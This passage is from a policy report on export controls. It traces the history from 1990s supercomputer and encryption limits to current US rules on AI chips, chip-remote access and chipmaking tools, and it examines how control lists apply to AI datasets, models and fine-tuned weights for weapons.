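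The government then promised to review its policy every six months. In August 2000 it raised the limit from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS, according to the Federal Register (2000). It raised the limit again in January 2001, which Wagner, in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, counts as the sixth relaxation since 1993. A year later the limit rose from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Between 1996 and 2002 the limit therefore doubled about every 15 months. In 2004 a new desktop could reach 12,000 MTOPS, almost the limit that had applied to China five years before.

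Even with a higher limit, a country could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole control system ineffective for that reason. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. One Indian institution advertised its own cluster design while it was on an American list of buyers suspected of helping to develop weapons of mass destruction or missiles. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters produced "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos noted that a cluster is harder to run than to build, since the operators have to schedule jobs and move data by hand. That difficulty caused some delay, but the necessary skill was spreading too.

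Diversion was also a problem. The 1996 reform left exporters to decide whether a customer was civilian or military. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence.

### Encryption and intrusion software

The United States treated encryption software as a munition until the end of 1996. Firms could easily get export permission only for weak versions. Netscape's international browser used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while its American version used 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on university computers.

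Stronger encryption software spread abroad despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters then published the source code as a printed book, which the rules on electronic exports did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. By 1999, a George Washington University survey had found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

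Banks and online shops needed encryption as well, so the controls increasingly hurt American companies while doing little to keep encryption from anyone else. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list in 1996. In January 2000 the government allowed firms to export retail encryption products of any strength to most destinations after a single technical review. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption once required for export, which let attackers make modern browsers use breakable keys.

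Wassenaar members met a similar difficulty when they listed intrusion software in December 2013. They wanted to restrict tools that police and intelligence agencies in repressive states use to break into phones and computers. The text covered systems that create, deliver or control the intruding code, and the technology for developing that code. But security researchers exchange much the same information when they warn a manufacturer about a flaw. After the US Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015, companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In 2017 members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

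The narrower control has had some effect on companies that sell surveillance systems openly. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former executives of one such company, FinFisher, with supplying software to Turkey without a licence. A control on sellers can work here, even though a control on the underlying knowledge cannot, because these companies have offices, invoices and customers who need technical support.

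### Satellites, GPS and the rivals that controls create

Satellites should be easy to control because they are large, expensive and difficult to build, and nobody can hide a launch. In March 1999 Congress moved American commercial communications satellites from the dual-use list to the munitions list, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating launch failures. The rule covered parts as well as whole satellites, even when they were sold to allies.

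American manufacturers almost completely stopped launching on Chinese rockets, which was one of Congress's aims. But foreign customers disliked the delays, and the European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space offered satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, several of which launched on Chinese rockets. American companies lost market share, although economists disagree about how much of the loss the rule caused. Congress allowed the government to reverse the rule in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the dual-use list the next year, though exports to China remained forbidden.

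The United States had a stronger position with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) notes that GPS began in the military and spread to civilians, the opposite of the usual path for AI. The Pentagon owned every satellite, and from 1990 it degraded the civilian signal so that users' positions would be wrong by up to about 100 metres. It had to suspend this during the Gulf War because its own troops were short of military receivers and carried civilian ones. The US Coast Guard later broadcast corrections that removed most of the error for ships near the coast. President Clinton ended the degradation of the signal in May 2000.

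Other governments had meanwhile concluded that they should not depend on a GPS signal the Pentagon could degrade. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, and it began serving users in 2016. China completed the global version of BeiDou in 2020. Both also had commercial motives, and Russia had started its system during the Cold War. Still, the American monopoly over a service that others needed gave them a reason to build replacements, although doing so took well over a decade.

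### How AI chips, weights and algorithms compare

Controls have lasted longest on things that few suppliers made, that were bulky, that took practical skill to build or use, and that needed facilities outsiders could see. The table below applies these four tests to the earlier cases and to AI. It lists closed weights, which a company keeps on its own servers, separately from open weights.

| Technology | Few suppliers | Bulky | Needs skill that is hard to acquire | Visible facilities |
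|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Supercomputers in the 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Clusters of ordinary computers in 2000 | No | Only when assembled | To run them | No |
| Communications satellites | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption software | No | No | Little | No |
| AI chips | Yes | Only in large numbers | To make them | In large numbers |
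| Closed model weights | Yes | No | Little, once copied | During training |
| Open model weights | No | No | Little | No |
| Algorithms | No | No | Partly | No |

Chips are the easiest AI component to control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that governments could track them because they are expensive and specialised, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are needed in thousands to build a leading model. They put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, or roughly $30,000 each. Because a single chip is valuable and small enough to carry by hand, it is far easier to smuggle than a centrifuge plant, but a data centre full of chips uses so much power that it is hard to hide.

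Closed weights resemble a trade secret. Few companies can produce the best ones, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined US and Chinese share of the computing power for leading models at about 90 per cent. But a single theft or decision to publish permanently ends control over the weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Chip controls still matter after the weights have spread, because recipients need hardware to run them.

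Algorithms are the hardest to control. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that about half of the technical advances behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about $250,000 worth of chips at the price above. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A control on algorithms would have to rely on the scarcity of skilled people, since perhaps only tens of thousands can advance the most capable systems, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. But those people can change employers or emigrate, and AI is taking over part of their work.

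Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI also fits some of its components better than others. Algorithms and open weights belong in the dead zone with cyber weapons. Large collections of chips are easier to find and count, though their use remains hard to check.

### Does the concentration of chipmaking change the answer?

Supporters of chip controls answer the supercomputer precedent by arguing that no earlier computing industry was so concentrated. Scher names only four companies that make cutting-edge chips: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country that loses access to these suppliers cannot simply switch to others, as buyers of encryption could.

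Export controls on computers failed even though production was concentrated. Few companies made supercomputers in the 1980s, and Intel dominated the market for desktop processors in 1999. The United States could have restricted those processors but chose not to, because offices around the world wanted them. Buyers then assembled powerful machines from parts that no government was willing to control.

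AI chips are easier to control for now. Large data centres buy most of the powerful ones, so a licensing office has far fewer customers to examine than it would for desktop computers. A cluster of weaker chips can do the same work, but it needs more electricity and more elaborate connections between the chips. The satellite and GPS cases suggest that China will try to build its own suppliers, and SMIC's presence on Scher's list means that it has already started. Matching ASML and TSMC is probably harder than building a satellite, so the delay would be longer, though not permanent.

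Thresholds will also become outdated in a different way than in the 1990s, when officials had to keep raising them because ordinary machines kept overtaking them. Ordinary chips are improving now too, but so are the algorithms that run on them, and Scher and colleagues note that the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. A government that wanted to hold back a fixed level of capability would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, controlling more and more of the chips that civilians use.

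## How do export controls on AI chips work?

Under US law, whether an AI chip needs an export licence depends mainly on how much arithmetic it can do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the national control list for dual-use items. AI chips have their own entry on the list, and BIS scores them by total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can calculate from a manufacturer's data sheet.

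### Scoring a chip

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. Its score comes from this formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × length of the numbers in bits

The formula includes a 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets usually count both already, so in practice an exporter multiplies the advertised number of operations by the bit length. Many chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and weighting by length cancels this out. If different lengths still give different scores, the highest one counts. Exporters must ignore the doubled speed that manufacturers often advertise but that a chip reaches only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero.

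Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. BIS set the original listing threshold at 4,800 in October 2022. The table applies the formula to the H200 and five other chips, using their manufacturers' figures. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, are those the company announced in January 2026.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second × bits | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Within the January 2026 limits? |
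|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 | About 2,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 | 20,912 | 4.4 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 29 | 22,000 | No |

Under the January 2026 limits, BIS will consider the sale of a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls below the TPP limit by less than half a per cent, so officials seem to have set the limits to fit products already on the market rather than a level of military danger.

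Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. It matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new piece of text. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, an H200 can read them 48 times a second and a B200 80 times. This limits how fast each chip can answer a single user, however fast it does arithmetic. Nvidia has built a chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory, which a control based on TPP alone would miss.

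### From the first controls to the Diffusion Framework

Under the October 2022 rules, exporting a chip to China required a licence only if the chip had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, the first only barely. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

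BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also introduced "performance density", the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, to catch small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. Chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 now needed a licence if their performance density was high enough. The revision extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated.

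Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under a limit of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and its density of about 2.9 was under 3.2, the level at which the controls would have covered it even at that TPP. But it had most of the H200's memory bandwidth, which made it good at running models. The government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

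The Biden administration had also tried to regulate the supply of chips worldwide. In January 2025, days before the administration left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which divided countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain and Japan, which could buy chips freely. Most countries, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia, were in the second tier. BIS would normally approve their orders, but only up to a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H200s, did not count towards the cap. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo formed the third tier, whose orders BIS would normally refuse.

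Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could avoid the national caps by accepting limits on where they put their computing power, with no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. The framework also covered the weights of some closed models.

Industry and several partner governments objected to the framework. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the text nevertheless stayed in the regulations. BIS did not formally remove it until November 2026.

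### The conditions for selling an H200 to China

For most of this period, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial": exporters could apply but should expect a refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, changed this to case-by-case review for chips below the two limits, though officials may still refuse. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and exporters must meet a series of conditions.

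The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The exporter reports how many units it has shipped to American customers and explains any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.

To protect American customers, the exporter certifies that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal waiting times. It must also show that the sales will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Read strictly, these conditions would be hard to meet for any company with a long queue of American orders, because older and newer chips often depend on the same factories.

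Total sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of its sales for use in the United States. The exporter measures sales by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of all units shipped between the chip's first sale and the date of the application. For a single model, this gives the same answer as counting chips. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for the Chinese market, like the H20, would have an allowance of zero.

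The exporter also confirms that the chips are not for a military or intelligence user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Because forbidden users may not reach the chips over a network either, the buyer has to describe how it screens its customers and guards the building that houses the chips. The exporter gives BIS a list of expected remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

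Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter stated. Nvidia's chips are made in Asia, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that routing them through the United States for testing also let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

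Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip, and a company can count its sales. But BIS gets most of its information about the users from the buyer. Case-by-case review also gives the officials in charge a lot of discretion. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

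### How the 50 per cent cap differs from an arms treaty ceiling

The European treaty of 1990 limited the number of tanks each side could hold, regardless of where they came from, whereas the 50 per cent cap applies to one company's sales of one product. AMD's sales of the MI325X have a separate allowance, and neither company has to count chips that China makes, buys from other suppliers or smuggles in. China could therefore stay within every allowance and still add as much computing power as its own factories could supply.

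The cap also rises as American customers buy more H200s. If they bought another 200,000, the Chinese allowance would rise by 100,000, and it would not fall if they later scrapped those chips. A ceiling on tanks gives a neighbour a fixed number to plan against, whereas this allowance depends on what American cloud companies buy. The cap also does not hold the overall balance between the two countries at two to one. American purchases of Blackwell and Rubin chips do not raise the allowance, so the American lead could keep growing even if China bought every H200 it was allowed.

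Like the January rule, the naval treaties between the world wars used ratios, but those were ratios of fleets, and Japan signed the treaties. China has promised nothing under the January rule and can ignore it without breaking an agreement. The United States has not limited itself either, and BIS can change the percentage at any time.

Coe and Vaynman found that arms control agreements often fail because inspections expose too much. Limiting sales avoids this problem because the United States can enforce the limit from the seller's own records, without inspecting Chinese data centres to count China's chips. But the United States then learns much less about what China has, which it needs to know to judge whether a build-up is destabilising.

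The Diffusion Framework came closer to a ceiling because it set a fixed quantity of chips for each second-tier country. But it limited how many chips a country could buy rather than how many it could hold, and most of the capped countries were friendly or neutral.

### How many H200s has China bought?

Nvidia exported very few H200 chips to China in the first months. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China had its own approval process and issued its first permits in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

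Sales then rose sharply but had stopped by November. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, announced in November that shipments had ended and that the company's forecasts included no more. If an H200 costs about as much as the $30,000 H100, the quarter's sales came to roughly 80,000 chips. By comparison, the Diffusion Framework would have let a country such as Poland buy about 50,000 over three years.

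There is no sign that the 50 per cent cap held sales down. Technopolis News reports that China had been refusing most deliveries. It quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, who thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better chips from Nvidia.

### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can also build or rent a data centre in another country. The October 2023 revision covered building by requiring a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Chips going to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence, as did chips going to the parent.

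The Diffusion Framework moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing section. For a year after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. GAO could not make BIS enforce anything, but the decision left companies even less sure which rules applied.

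On 31 May 2026, BIS answered the exporters' question, saying that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the framework and so had remained in force. Exporters who had assumed otherwise may have broken the law. The guidance allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using chips they already had, but it did not define the term or set an end date. Exporters could no longer rely on a customer's address and had to trace the chain of ownership behind the customer.

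The guidance did not settle how the rules applied when a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. No controlled item crossed a border, so a Chinese developer could lawfully use chips abroad that it could not import.

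BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries. A data centre operator needs a licence if it starts providing such a service later. Operators already providing one had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

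"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. A customer renting a cluster like DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which had a combined TPP of about 32 million, would be well over the limit. Operators must combine the TPP of data centres that they have linked to work as one. A company that rented 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators would apparently stay under the limit. It would struggle to train one large model on chips divided this way, but it could run many copies of a trained one.

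The same rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Even at the third quarter's pace, direct H200 sales to China would have been worth less than $10 billion a year. If the forecast is roughly right, the trade through other countries was worth much more than the sales the January rule regulated.

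### The machines that make chips

Chip controls give China a reason to make its own chips, so the United States has also tried to limit China's ability to make them. The rules of October 2022 restricted American equipment, and help from American citizens, for Chinese factories producing advanced chips. Important machines came from other countries, so the United States needed their cooperation. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced chip-printing machines to China. In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for some of the older generation as well, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment.

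Compared with chips, chipmaking machines have more of the features that made uranium enrichment controllable. They are large, only a few companies can build the best ones, and they need regular servicing by specialist engineers. The controls act slowly because they do not affect chips or machines that China already has. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, still produced fairly advanced chips by running older machines over the same layer several times, at greater expense and with more waste.

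*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, a rule BIS published in the Federal Register in December 2024, added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip. A Chinese factory that can make the processor still needs this memory, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of it. The rule also clarified controls on the software keys that unlock chipmaking tools, so that a supplier could not evade a restriction on a program by delivering the program and its key separately. Under the foreign-produced direct product rule named in the title, BIS can require a licence for a product that a foreign factory makes using certain American technology or equipment, even if the product has never been in the United States.

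Companies sometimes misjudge how far this authority reaches. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, moved the final assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea after BIS restricted one of its customers. Its compliance staff concluded that this work made the machines Korean products, but they had used a test from import law that the export regulations do not contain. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which Miller & Chevalier describe as the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales.

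A Chinese firm can also design a chip and pay a foreign company to make it. Since January 2025, factories that make advanced chips for outside designers have had to presume that each one is a controlled AI chip unless BIS has approved the designer or other evidence shows that it isn't. The November 2026 rule gives designers from China and other restricted countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

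### The AI Overwatch and MATCH bills

BIS can tighten or loosen nearly all of this alone. It issued the January rule without first inviting public comment, as the law allows. Many members of Congress want BIS to have less discretion, and in December 2026 they were close to achieving that. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that three export control bills were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The previous year, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act.

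The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Such sales already face a presumption of denial, since a B200's TPP of 36,000 is far above the limit of 21,000. The Act would mainly prevent the administration from reversing the policy on its own during that time, as it did with the H20 and the H200. H200 sales would still be eligible for case-by-case review, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

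The MATCH Act is meant to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. The most important company affected is ASML, a Dutch firm. If the Dutch government agreed, the bill would close a gap between the two countries' rules. If it did not, Washington would have to use its claimed authority over foreign products against an ally, which could encourage European manufacturers to remove American parts, as satellite makers did after 1999. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling.

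China's government had already objected in July, when congressional leaders first moved to add the bills to the defence package, calling the restrictions a danger to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

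## When do control lists cover AI algorithms, training data and models?

The Wassenaar lists have no entry specifically for AI models. A company exporting a model or training data has to work out whether it counts as part of a listed item, such as a guided weapon. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* (2026), Kolja Brockmann's analysis for SIPRI, explains how exporters and officials can approach that question and where the rules don't answer it. The tests for software and data depend on judging what they were designed to do, unlike the control on AI chips, which uses a performance score.

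### Software, technology and the tests for each

Control lists cover intangible items as either "software", meaning programs, or "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This information can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints and formulae, or technical assistance. Brockmann thinks the definition of technology could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) includes algorithms and source code among its examples of technology.

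Trained models are hard to classify as either software or technology. The British list defines a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out, whereas model weights are numbers that a separate program uses to do something such as label a picture. An exporter who sends both is fairly clearly exporting software, but one who sends only the weights may be exporting technology, which is subject to a different test.

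Unless a list describes software by its technical parameters, the software needs a licence only if someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required", which the British list limits to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item's controlled performance. For a listed thermal camera, the design of the detector would probably count as "required", but the instructions for charging the battery would not.

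The Wassenaar munitions list covers military software in ML21 and military technology in ML22. The British version of ML21 covers software for developing, producing, operating or maintaining anything on the military list. ML22 covers the technology required for the same purposes, and Britain also includes the source code of military software in this entry.

States generally exempt basic scientific research, anything in the public domain, and software that shops sell without restriction. Under the catch-all controls, an exporter still needs a licence for any software or technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Exporters usually need no licence to sell unlisted software to the army of a country that is not under an embargo.

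### Why a learning algorithm almost never qualifies

Most modern AI models learn by backpropagation. The computer compares the model's answers with the correct ones, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. A weapon may need backpropagation to learn to recognise tanks, but software that finds tumours in hospital scans depends on it too, so it is not "peculiarly responsible" for recognising tanks. Researchers published it decades ago, so the public-domain exemption would apply anyway.

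Brockmann suggests looking for signs of a specific purpose at each stage of a model's development, from setting its goals and preparing the data to choosing a learning method and training the weights. It is hard to tell a model's purpose from a folder of raw photographs, but it becomes easier as people select, label and alter them to suit what they want the model to do. Arms manufacturers often prepare or commission their own datasets, which also makes the purpose easier to establish. The approach fails when a company builds a dataset for general use and an arms manufacturer later finds it good enough to use.

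To see how the tests work, suppose three British firms want to supply the state described earlier, which disputes a border province with its neighbour and is under no arms embargo.

### A dataset of labelled armoured vehicles

A data company is selling a drone manufacturer 200,000 thermal images of armoured vehicles, taken from above. The company's analysts have outlined every vehicle and recorded its type. The manufacturer will use the images to train a seeker, the part of a loitering munition that finds and follows a target.

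Images used to train a military drone's seeker to recognise tanks are not instructions for a computer, so a licensing officer would treat them as technology and look for a listed item that they help to develop. Military drones fall under entry ML10 of the British list, and ML11 covers all electronic guidance equipment. The officer must then decide whether the images are "required" for the seeker. They probably are if the manufacturer specified the vehicles, camera angles and type of sensor, and the seeker could not reliably recognise tanks without them. A charity might use the same images to locate wrecks that need clearing, but that would not exempt them, because the British definition allows different goods to share required technology. The case for control would be much weaker for daylight photographs of museum tanks collected for a computer game.

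The dataset might also count as a military "library", which Britain lists under ML17. A library is a collection of technical information that can improve a system's performance when consulted. The definition fits a file of radar signatures that a weapon uses in flight better than it fits training images, which developers use before the weapon leaves the factory. Officers could reasonably disagree about whether the entry applies.

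The officer would need to see the customer's specification and know where the images came from, which sensor they suit and whether a comparable collection is already public. The company cannot claim the public-domain exemption just because it took the images from the internet, since its selection and labels are new. Officials in another country might decide that the data is not technology, since neither the Wassenaar definition of technology nor the British one mentions datasets.

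### An image-recognition model sold off the shelf

A software company has a website where anyone can buy a program that recognises several thousand everyday objects, including lorries and aircraft. No list entry describes the program, and the company did not design it for a listed item. The exemption for retail software would probably apply in any case. The defence ministry of a state under no embargo can therefore buy it without a licence. Because there is no embargo, the catch-all would apply only if the ministry wanted the program for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems.

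In practice, no officer is likely to hear of the sale. One who did would have to focus on the customer and its plans, because the program itself contains no evidence of either.

That changes if the company adapts the program for the ministry. *The Militarization of Technology* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) describes a reported contract under which RealNetworks would adapt its facial recognition software for a small autonomous aircraft. The US Army wanted it for special operations, including surveillance and target acquisition. A British company that did similar work for a foreign army would be modifying software for military use, and would probably need a licence. Even an engineer who helped the customer make the changes over a video call might be exporting technical assistance.

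National practice differs most over the phrase "specially designed". American regulations define it at length and exclude software that its developers intended for both listed and unlisted products, provided records from the time of development prove this. The British and EU lists use the phrase without a general definition, so more depends on the officer's judgement. Bromley and Maletta also report that, for software customers use through the cloud, states disagree on whether the exporter needs a licence when it uploads the software, when it gives somebody access, or when somebody downloads it.

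### An open-weight model adapted for a munition's seeker

A defence contractor downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on pictures of armoured vehicles (fine-tuning), and shrinks it to run on a loitering munition's processor. The contractor needs no licence for the download because the original weights are public. The new weights are not public and have been modified for a listed weapon, so the contractor needs a licence for them under ML21 or ML22, even though most of the work went into a civilian model.

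Engineers often fine-tune a model by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the originals unchanged. Suppose a contractor sends a customer only the additions, which take up 50 megabytes, and tells them to download the original 10-gigabyte model. The additions would still need a licence, but the original model would not, because "required" technology is only the portion responsible for the controlled performance. The contractor also could not avoid the control by putting the model in a hobby drone that no list mentions, because ML21 includes software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment.

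Publishing the new weights would be a more promising way around the control. The British military list refers to exceptions for technology under ML22 but does not do so for software under ML21, so the outcome might depend on whether the weights are technology or software. Countries also treat publication differently. The US Commerce Department's regulations generally do not cover published material, while a European authority may regard posting listed technology online as an export that needs a licence.

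An American contractor would also have to find out which department's rules applied. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that the State Department's Munitions List covers some military drones and that the Commerce Department controls others under entry 9A610. The State Department, whose rules on publication are stricter, would probably control an armed munition.

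The licensing officer would want to know what data the contractor used, what hardware the model runs on, how well it performed in tests and whether a person has to approve each attack. This is legally the clearest of the three cases, but the customer can easily avoid the control by downloading the public weights and having its own engineers fine-tune them at home.

### No common standard for refusing a licence

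Classification determines whether an export needs a licence, but an official still has to decide whether to grant it. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, treaties and supplier regimes make clear when to refuse. For conventional arms, states have the Arms Trade Treaty's criteria and a duty under the Geneva Conventions to respect humanitarian law and ensure that others do. Brockmann finds that, after many years of discussion, states have still not codified which military uses of AI carry overriding risks and which they should treat like any other military use of software. The unsettled uses include selecting targets and advising commanders. Talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), but they have not produced a standard that licensing officers could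 apply.

Two conscientious officials could therefore reach opposite decisions about the fine-tuned model, because one might see it as a routine improvement to a guided weapon and the other as a step towards weapons that select their own targets. One Wassenaar member's refusal does not bind the others, so the customer can apply to a less strict member. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Qiao-Franco and Javadi call the lists themselves subjective and politically driven because states have not agreed what belongs on them.

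The "required" and "specially designed" tests also fit poorly with the aim of preventing destabilising accumulations, because they concern how and why an item was made, whereas a neighbour's security depends on what the buyer does with it. The off-the-shelf program is not controlled, but once military engineers had adapted it, it might help the state's army almost as much as the dataset.

### Four proposed remedies

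Brockmann proposes that governments state which end uses of AI should trigger controls, and which deserve especially strict treatment, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. They could also publish their interpretations of "required" and "specially designed". Both steps require little effort, and a government can take them on its own. Clear guidance would help honest exporters most, but others could use it to describe a military dataset in civilian terms, so officers would still need access to contracts and development records.

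Another remedy is to list narrow AI systems, such as facial recognition, and give technical parameters that would make it easier to classify the data and models behind them. BIS tried such an entry in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in aerial and satellite images. The entry covered only programs with certain features, including a graphical interface for marking samples.

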